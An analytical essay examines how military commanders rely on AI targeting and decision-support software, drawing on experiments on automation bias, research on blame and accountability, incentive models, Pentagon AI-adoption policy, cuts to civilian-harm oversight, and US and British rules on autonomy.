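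Kahn and colleagues tried to account for differences in skill. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The gap remains after these adjustments, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

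The groups differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen from chatbots how AI can be wrong. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. West Point also selects its students. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training in warfighting and AI probably helped, but they acknowledge they can't prove it.

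The comparison also suggests that surveys of general trust in AI may not show how much people will rely on it. The cadets scored 0.61 on a general trust scale and the civilians 0.59, yet the civilians deferred to advice much more often. The groups differed more on whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, those who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

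The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it did not help the cadets, because the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right. It would help a commander only if the test results she hears about also hold in battle.

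Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are much more likely to reject good advice from an AI than to accept bad advice. They report the first error, algorithm aversion, in 44.4 per cent of cases for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians, and the second, automation bias, in 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. The counts in the paper cast doubt on this conclusion. The cadets played 1,180 of the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or 519. The analysis covers 516 cases, so it seems to include nearly every round with advice, although Kahn and colleagues say it covers only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516 cases, and they count 229 of these as aversion. But a cadet can reject correct advice only after first giving a wrong answer, and people who scored 77 per cent in practice are unlikely to have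 been wrong that often. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet and the AI had probably agreed from the start.

If so, the figure for aversion is much too high. The figures for automation bias are too low, because they include rounds in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent better reflect how often people made an error by following the AI's advice.

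### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to the decision to kill, which nobody had to make in the aircraft experiments. The researchers reconstructed the screen and functions of a real AI system for military targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

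According to Shereshevsky's (2026) summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias. He points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume, usually without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, and that many overlook research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high.

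The experiments are good evidence that soldiers don't always prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Participants may have had good reasons to doubt the software, such as press reports about errors by Lavender, so the experiments don't show that the soldiers were wrong to prefer the human.

Comparing officers' trust in human and machine advice can miss that they trust both too much. Suppose that only 60 of every 100 strikes proposed by either source deserve approval, and an officer approves 90 of every 100 from human analysts and 80 of every 100 from software. She trusts the software less than the analysts, but she still approves at least 20 of its strikes that she should have refused.

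The results are hard to reconcile with the account of the Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. The army disputes such accounts. If they are accurate, the difference may arise because the experiment could copy the system's screen but not weeks of repetitive work or superiors who want more targets. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. One reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the paper, wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Shereshevsky himself calls the project a single study with clear limitations.

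Even if officers are reluctant to approve the software's targets, the number of strikes may not fall. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. In this illustrative case, officers could reject nine out of ten of the system's targets and still approve about 1,800. He considers the scale and speed of such systems a more profound risk than automation bias, but his argument is theoretical and he has not tested it.

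### What explanations change

Shereshevsky also reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reprints, makes a slightly weaker claim. It says "explainable AI" features, which show users the reasons behind an output, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

This might work because it gives the commander evidence to check. If the software at the road junction reports only that a vehicle is 85 per cent likely to be a hostile tank, she can only accept or reject the number. If it also shows the outline of a turret and an intercepted radio signal, she can look for the turret in the video and ask her signals staff about the intercept.

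Explanations can make officers approve more strikes without improving their decisions. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are unsound. Without explanations, an officer approves 48 of the sound ones and 8 of the unsound ones. With explanations, she approves 70 in all. If 64 of those are sound and 6 unsound, the explanations have helped her tell the difference. If 56 are sound and 14 unsound, they have mainly made her more agreeable, and wrongful strikes have risen from 8 to 14. She is less averse to the software's advice in both cases, so researchers need to know which recommendations were sound before they can say whether explanations improved her judgement.

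A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The review suggests that designs work best when they prompt people to question an output and check it independently. The mixed results in the two reviews by Vaccaro and her co-authors also suggest that explanations don't always help.

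In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to follow an algorithm described as extensively tested than one described as still in training. This information made less difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Showing sceptical officers a reliable tool's test results may therefore do little to persuade them to use it.

### Labels on the screen

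*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a more realistic exercise, although participants still sat at a computer. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 with 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner with a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

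In one set of clips, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached a soldier. In the other, a stranger with a gun or a phone walked past. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. The researchers made some labels correct and others incorrect. Neither kind had a statistically significant effect on how often the cadets made the right decision.

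The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted what they could see for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report by the same team, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in their own perception. The researchers had also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. An armed force that warns its operators about automation bias could get the same result.

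The cadets' confidence was not always justified. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices, they imply that in the sharper cabin clips the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. The right decision in the camera clips was to hold fire, so the cadets usually chose to shoot someone who posed no threat. They could have learned from a correct label that the object was a camera, but the labels did not measurably help.

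With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Within its margin of error, correct labels could have raised the 29 per cent to about 38. In the blurrier cabin clips, cadets did somewhat worse without labels, as would make sense if people use software more when they can't see well, but the difference was probably due to chance. It was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the estimates also imply that incorrect labels helped at least as much as correct ones.

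### Why the results differ

In the Israeli experiments, refusing advice meant no strike, so participants could refuse out of either concern for civilians or distrust of software. The comparison with human intelligence officers partly separates these motives, because participants could refuse the officers' targets too. The experiments did not test situations in which refusing advice could endanger the commander's own forces. A commander who ignores a warning about an incoming missile may lose her ship, so high stakes could make her more willing to follow the software.

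People seem to rely more on AI advice when a task is harder. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effects of haste, poor visibility and tiredness. Time pressure doesn't always lead people to follow the machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* showed when they misread or misreported correct data.

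The cadets could check the advice because they could see the stranger, which probably explains much of the Australian result. A commander who approves strikes from a ranked list may see little beyond what the software shows her, and so have little evidence of her own to prefer over its advice. The study is therefore more useful for predicting how a gunner will treat labels in a sight than how a headquarters will treat a list of targets.

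Expertise in the task and knowledge of AI can have different effects. Good performers in the aircraft experiment changed their answers less often, while people with a moderate background in AI changed theirs more often than people with very little. The cadets and the public are poor substitutes for a senior targeting officer, who may have decades of experience with targets and only a few months with machine learning.

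The participants could also refuse the advice, which soldiers can't always do. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame the resulting errors on the senior people who chose those procedures, not on operator bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 are an example, since the army had trained them to trust the software. An experiment on individuals could therefore find no automation bias even where an army's procedures require personnel to trust a system too much.

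The aircraft experiments also tested only automation bias errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. According to officials, some staff at US Central Command made this second error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. An officer who is good at rejecting bad recommendations may still miss a problem the software doesn't flag.

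None of these studies followed serving commanders through sustained combat, where reliance would probably change with experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Lushenko cites research in which users began with high trust and lost it as the system made mistakes. Participants in the aircraft experiments got feedback only during practice, before they received any advice, so they could not learn when the adviser was reliable. Officers who have used the same software for three months will have seen it succeed and fail many times. Their trust may be too high shortly before its first serious mistake and then drop too far.

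## What do commanders and armed forces gain or lose by giving up control?

Participants in the experiments on trust could follow or refuse a machine's advice without consequences for themselves. A serving officer's choice affects her unit, her reputation and perhaps her next posting. She may rely on software she distrusts because her headquarters expects it, or ignore software she trusts because she would have to answer for its mistakes. Her army's interests in the matter don't always match hers.

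### Speed, workload and scale

Speed is a reason to give up control, most strongly in air defence, where a commander who insists on deciding for herself may run out of time. Faster decisions matter less when other steps cause most of the delay. Suppose a strike requires 20 minutes of staff work after the first sighting, then a 40-minute flight. Software that does the staff work in one minute cuts the total from 60 minutes to 41. If the aircraft can take off while the staff are still working, the software may save no time.

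A faster decision may also leave out information that would have changed it. The congressional hearing that Military Times covered opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004, when a US squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The case shows what an army could lose by leaving such a decision to software that detects only the gunfire. It doesn't favour slow decisions in general, because Ellison needed only a moment.

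One gain is accuracy. Kirichenko (2025) reports that in Ukraine, AI has raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, from between 30 and 50 per cent to about 80 per cent. That means 100 hits would take about 125 drones instead of 200 or more. A Ukrainian drone maker estimates that automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of the targets. Kirichenko's figure may be higher because it describes drones homing in on targets that a pilot has already chosen. If so, the army gets much of the benefit while pilots still choose the targets.

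Workload also encourages delegation, since a staff with hundreds of reports to read will welcome help. However, people don't always use the time they save to think harder. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites research on automated cockpits in which pilots generally became less aware of the situation as automation increased, and their skills faded. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that less automation in software for commanders means more work, but that the work keeps people engaged in the decision.

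Scale is the hardest gain to refuse, but it can increase the number of mistakes even when the error rate falls. Suppose a staff working alone judges 100 targets and gets 10 wrong. With software, its error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but it now judges 1,000 targets and gets 50 wrong. The army can truthfully say that it has become more accurate, and it strikes 950 correct targets instead of 90, but it also makes five times as many mistakes.

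### Who takes the blame?

Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes how people blame a human operator for an accident even though she had limited control over the automated system involved. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a fault in the cooling system, a relief valve opened as intended but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged pipes. Journalists nevertheless blamed human error in early headlines.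 A presidential commission recognised the wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can produce the same result. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two fairly young pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the aircraft stalled. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

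The *Vincennes* fits this pattern. The Navy found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread the data, but the design itself may have made that fatal misreading likely. Cummings notes that the display didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

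Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine displayed an error message implying that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians could not tell that patients were receiving too much. Investigators also had months to trace the fault before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. She writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

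The idea also fits junior personnel better than commanders. An analyst who accepts a wrong label may have had no say in which software she used or how much time she had to check the label. A commander may have decided both, and her position makes her responsible for much that she can't control directly. She has more reason to complain of unfair blame if her superiors imposed the system on her than if she chose to rely on it.

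Cummings describes the opposite effect, a "moral buffer", in which a computer interface puts psychological distance between people and what they do. A commander who orders a strike because the software recommended it may feel that the software, or whoever approved its use, shares the burden. Dobos and colleagues, who ran the Australian experiment with labels on a screen, explain why this could be tempting. If civilians die, an officer who followed her own judgement cannot escape regret, but deferring to a machine would let her spread the responsibility. A book chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), similarly warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can serve as "moral insulation". It argues that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's choices, not from the technology itself.

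Cummings supports her idea with Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 per cent when the victim was somewhere else. This is evidence about distance from the victim and obedience to a person, but it doesn't show that a computer's recommendation adds to the effect, and commanders gave orders from far away long before they had software.

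An officer could experience both effects over the same strike. The buffer might make her feel less responsible and approve the strike lightly, because the machine seems to share the decision. The crumple zone might then leave her as the only one held responsible at the inquiry. The army would be making careless decisions and assigning blame for them unfairly.

Officers may take more care if they expect to answer for their decisions. Cummings cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation followed fewer wrong prompts, missed fewer problems that the automation had not flagged, and performed better overall. An army could require officers to explain their decisions without relying on punishment for bad results. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups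 tend to feel less responsible. But the usual reason for having several officers check a target is that one may catch what another missed.

### What experiments show about blame

Civilian research on cars gives some support to the crumple zone idea. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) compared accidents in fully autonomous cars with accidents in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When the driver in charge made a mistake and the other partner failed to correct it, people blamed a machine less than a human. They also blamed the machine less in shared cars than in the fully autonomous one, where its blame score averaged 75.6. When one partner wrongly took over from a driver who was doing fine, the human scored 53.4 and the machine 49.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

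A commander who approves a bad recommendation resembles the partner who fails to correct a mistake. If people judge strikes as they judge car accidents, her approval will reduce the blame on the machine, which gives its makers a reason to want her in the loop. But people may well judge the two differently, because they expect soldiers, unlike drivers, to use force deliberately.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments about military uses of AI, run on a representative sample of the US public. The experiments varied how much autonomy the machine and the human each had. They measured how much people supported using force, trusted the system and, when a mistake killed civilians, blamed the drone operator. The machine's autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. But as its autonomy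 increased, people blamed the operator less and had less interpersonal trust in the system, the sort of trust they would place in another person.

Elish could still be right even though the public did not simply blame the nearest human, because an operator's blame can fall and still be excessive. Suppose her share of control drops from 100 to 10 per cent while her blame drops from 80 points to 50. She gets less blame than before, but far more relative to her control. To test for a crumple zone, researchers would need to compare the fall in blame with the fall in control.

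The experiments by Zwald and colleagues are also about operators, but someone more senior usually decides whether to delegate. People who excuse the operator of a highly autonomous drone may blame the general who deployed it. Investigating boards and superiors, rather than the public, decide an officer's career, and they may have their own reasons to blame a person or protect a programme. The drop in interpersonal trust could harm the armed forces as a whole, which need public support for a long war.

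### How blame could distort a commander's choice

A simple model shows what these effects could do to a commander's choice. Let *G* be the mission gain from delegating a decision to a machine, compared with making it herself. *G* counts everything the army values, including the harm that mistakes do. The commander also has a private concern, the blame she will receive for a mistake. If *p* is the chance of error and *B* is the personal cost of blame, with *d* for delegating and *r* for retaining the decision, she delegates when

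*G > p(d)·B(d) − p(r)·B(r)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose also that the commander receives 100 units of blame for a machine's error, because people ask why she left such a decision to a computer, and 30 for her own. Her expected blame is 0.05 × 100, or 5, if she delegates and 0.10 × 30, or 3, if she doesn't. She therefore delegates only when *G* exceeds 2. The army loses every improvement worth less than that, even though the machine makes half as many mistakes.

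Now suppose she receives less blame for the machine's errors, only 10 for each one. Her expected blame from delegating falls to 0.5, and she delegates whenever *G* exceeds −2.5. She would accept an arrangement with a *G* of −2, which leaves the army worse off, because it protects her from blame.

If the army wants her to decide on *G* alone, her expected blame has to be the same either way. With these error rates, her blame for a machine's error would have to be 60, twice that for her own, because the machine errs half as often. Few armies could set blame so precisely, and a commander rarely knows the true error rates. Still, the model explains why urging officers to trust a good machine may achieve little if they expect heavy blame for its mistakes.

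The commander's third option is to keep the right to approve but accept whatever the machine recommends. If an inquiry treats a mistaken approval like any other mistake of hers, her expected blame is only 0.05 × 30, or 1.5. If the delay from approval reduces mission gain by half a point, she would still prefer this option to open delegation, and she would prefer it to deciding herself whenever *G* exceeds −1. An army that punishes open delegation harshly might therefore get routine deference instead, with an officer's name on every decision. The third option loses its advantage if inquiries punish a careless approval as severely as a delegated error.

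### Fear of falling behind

Armies also delegate because they expect their enemies to. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, quotes the US Air Force's chief of staff as saying that whichever military masters human-machine teams will have a "critical advantage". Rivals also influence public opinion. Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent opposed it, but 53 per cent would support it if other nations developed them first.

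A small game shows how this pressure works. Two armies each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate, and the first number in each cell is Army A's payoff. The numbers are again invented:

| | Army B keeps approval | Army B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Army A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each army starts with 3 points. An army that delegates decisions to machines loses 1 point through mistakes. If it is the only one to delegate, its speed also lets it take 2 points from the other side. Each army therefore gets one point more by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate and end up with 2 points each, although both would have had 3 if they had kept human approval.

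The result depends entirely on the assumption that an army gains more from speed than it loses through mistakes. If the faster army takes only half a point from the slower one, an army that delegates alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it had. If the other side delegates first, an army gets 2.5 by keeping approval and only 2 by delegating too. Both then do best to keep approval, and there is no race. But an army can't easily observe how much authority its enemy's software has or how well it works. Both armies could therefore delegate because each overestimates how much the other would gain from speed.

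Many officials take the value of speed for granted. Dobos and colleagues cite a researcher who sums up this belief as the mantra "faster war is better war". The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said at the launch of its 2026 strategy that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy, released under the previous administration, also listed fast "kill chains" among its aims.

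Lindsay (2023) argues that complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious military automation, as critics have recognised since the Cold War. AI works best in well-organised institutions with orderly procedures, so an army that adopts it will probably need more procedures to support it. He expects unmanageable administrative complexity as one unintended result. A headquarters could then spend the time it saves on each decision maintaining data and coordinating systems. Lindsay also expects automation to contribute to long, limited wars whose human suffering people fail to notice, and faster strikes may not bring victory any closer in such wars.

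Whether the faster side gains an advantage therefore depends on the task. When two ships fire missiles at each other, a few seconds can decide which one survives, and the first table may be about right. In a campaign that lasts months, an army can strike 1,000 targets a day and still choose the wrong ones. The DASH trials showed that software produces plans faster, but no participant fought an enemy who planned faster, so the trials can't show how much the extra speed helps.

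Ryseff warns that if American forces wait for mature AI tools before training with them, they may fall behind potential enemies such as Russia, which have more experience in real war. This is a good reason to bring prototypes into exercises early. But soldiers can gain this experience without giving up control, because they can learn a system's weaknesses while people still approve everything it proposes.

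### Orders to adopt AI

Political leaders in the United States have made adopting AI a priority. The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One of them, the Department of War's strategy (2026), calls for an "AI-first" force. It promises to reward people who redesign existing work around AI, and to find and remove bureaucratic barriers. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, are meant to demonstrate the pace leaders want.

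A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is set by statute. Air University reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". He listed testing and evaluation, data sharing, contracting and permission to run software on military networks among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

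All of this changes what a commander can expect for using the software or refusing it, though none of it orders her to accept a particular recommendation. Suppose that in the model above, visible use of AI improves her career prospects by 3. When she would be blamed heavily for machine errors, she previously delegated only if *G* exceeded 2. She now delegates if *G* exceeds −1, which includes some cases where delegating makes the mission worse. The reward is also more certain than the blame, because her superiors can see this month whether she uses AI, while a serious error may never happen or may come to light years later.

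A commander's career can also suffer when the machine fails. Lushenko suggests that if a war fails after leaders adopted a machine's recommendations, they could face consequences from censure to removal from command. That risk mostly concerns the most senior officers and gives them a reason not to delegate. Lower-ranking officers face social pressure to accept AI. Lushenko notes that people may profess trust in it because they think others expect them to, and that leaders set the norms by which subordinates behave. If a general opens every meeting by asking how the staff have used AI, a major who hasn't used it will feel pressure to start.

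The measures an army uses strengthen these habits. The Pentagon has publicised how many people use GenAI.mil, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* lists a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to keep the military's models level with commercial ones. These measures track access and speed. If one targeting cell accepts nearly all of the software's proposals and another rejects half of them after checking, the first will look better on use and output. It may really be better, but only a record of what each cell hit could show that. At the congressional hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how much of this data the Pentagon was collecting for its thousands of strikes. He recommended reviews after operations to check whether AI systems had correctly identified the intended targets.

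### The weakening of civilian-harm oversight

Part of the organisation that could have kept such records was shrinking. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and was building a data platform due to open in October 2025. By the end of September 2025, the deadline for the whole plan, it had not fully met any of the objectives.

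Some of the problems were older. Fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were mainly responsible for which actions until December 2024. Then, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The Secretary of War had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but much of the department did not wait for one. The department stopped funding the data platform, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. One combatant command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

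Here, institutional incentives worked without an order. Officers and officials saw what their leaders were likely to want and acted on it. They may adopt AI in the same way, without being told to use it for any particular decision.

The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands also warned that the cuts reduced readiness and increased the risk to missions and US personnel. Commanders therefore had military as well as humanitarian reasons to want the specialists. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the findings but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal legal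 requirements for the programme, and that a senior Democrat told the Army's leaders they were already breaking the law. Ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar complaint in a July 2026 letter, which The Intercept (2026) quotes.

Critics mostly think the review was too mild. Just Security notes concerns about the inspector general's political independence, although many of the findings agree with earlier outside research on the plan. In another article in The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence called the report a "whitewash". The same article says that on the day the report was released, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped the military do this.

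The AI-first strategy did not cause the cuts, which began almost a year earlier, and the inspector general was assessing the civilian-harm plan rather than the use of AI. But software that speeds up targeting creates more decisions to check, and the cuts leave fewer people to find the mistakes.

In the model, even a well-meaning commander can delegate when doing so leaves the army worse off. Suppose delegating brings a gain in speed worth 4 and extra civilian harm that the army would count as a loss of 5 if anyone recorded it. The true *G* is −1. If nobody records the harm, she sees a *G* of 4 and delegates, even where she expects heavy blame for the errors that do come to light. She isn't blamed for errors nobody discovers, but she also can't learn from them how reliable the software is. She might go on believing that it makes half as many mistakes as her staff when it makes more.

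### Professional identity and service culture

Professional identity is harder to measure than the other incentives, and it can make officers more or less willing to give up control. Officers spend years learning to make judgements under pressure, so they may resent software that does it for them. They may also fear losing the ability. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who leave ethical decisions to machines become worse at making them. The Air France pilots, who had lost practice in flying by hand, give some support to the general concern, but nobody has shown that officers lose moral judgement in the same way.

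Pride in command can also make delegation attractive. Nichols proposes putting AI agents under commanders, so that a commander who hands over a task is exercising authority. He insists that the commander must take responsibility for every risk, because giving an agent orders doesn't make it answerable for the result. In the model, this would keep the blame for machine errors high. Some officers might accept the flattering description of their job and still delegate very little.

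Armed forces have often been slow to change how they fight, and this culture makes them reluctant to give up control. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) gives the Cold War examples of early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both worked well enough to use long before they became central to operations. Testing took years, the services argued with each other, and doctrine changed slowly. Kreps contrasts this with AI, which has moved from research into combat at unprecedented speed. Software has an advantage here because an army can install a new version without buying a new aircraft.

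Resistance can also continue after a system arrives. Lushenko notes that sceptical personnel may intervene so often that they cancel its benefits. The army then pays for the software and the people to run it but works no faster than before.

Some of the old delays had better reasons than others. When two services argue over who will own a weapon, the delay helps the enemy and teaches nobody anything. Testing also takes time, but it can reveal what a system doesn't do. A Barrier Removal Board that judges requirements by how much they slow delivery may not distinguish between the two. Before the strike on Minab, a test of whether Maven flagged outdated intelligence would have delayed work, but it might have shown Central Command's staff that they had to check for outdated intelligence themselves.

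## What do the rules allow, and how do command cultures differ?

A commander who wants to hand a decision to software, or whose superiors push her to, must still follow written rules. Most of these rules deal with weapons, and they cover the use of force in some detail but contain much less about software that sorts and ranks targets beforehand.

### The American directive and its revision

The best-known rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides where,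 when and against what kind of target to launch a drone may therefore have exercised enough judgement, even if she never sees the particular target it hits.

The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, was a Pentagon official when the department revised the directive in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must use appropriate care and comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

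The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The software at the road junction does not meet this definition, because it recommends a strike and waits for a person to decide. A gunsight that points out targets to its operator is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive covers it. But a separate program that ranks a thousand targets on a headquarters screen fits neither category well.

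*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by counting any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon. It argues that officials look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones will soon be able to choose and strike targets by itself. Even this wider definition would leave out a program that ranks targets for an officer's approval. Such a program can lead to a kill without engaging anything, so the paper is wrong to say that the definition would cover anything whose actions can lead to a kill.

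On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about the update's contents in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is not clear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

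The memorandum hints at what the new version might allow. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. A person on the loop can do both, so this requirement doesn't mean that someone must approve each action. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes software. It holds commanders accountable at every level, although that passage concerns privacy and civil liberties, not decisions to strike.

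A second American text, a joint targeting doctrine, deals directly with targeting software. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without publishing it, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes its contents. The doctrine says people now initiate actions, and it envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast wars and enemy advances may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation doesn't replace human thinking.

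A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine was describing a possible future. The warning about over-reliance applies to the kind of mistake that officials reported at Central Command before the Minab strike. However, the doctrine does not provide the ethical guidelines it says such systems need.

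### Britain and the Political Declaration

British policy applies more clearly to decision support. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI throughout the department, including planning tools as well as missiles. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks over its whole life, and each major part of the department must have a senior officer responsible for how it uses AI. The policy puts into practice principles from 2022, when the ministry said it opposed weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one, but the British policy has the advantage that someone must write down a planning tool's risks before a headquarters depends on it.

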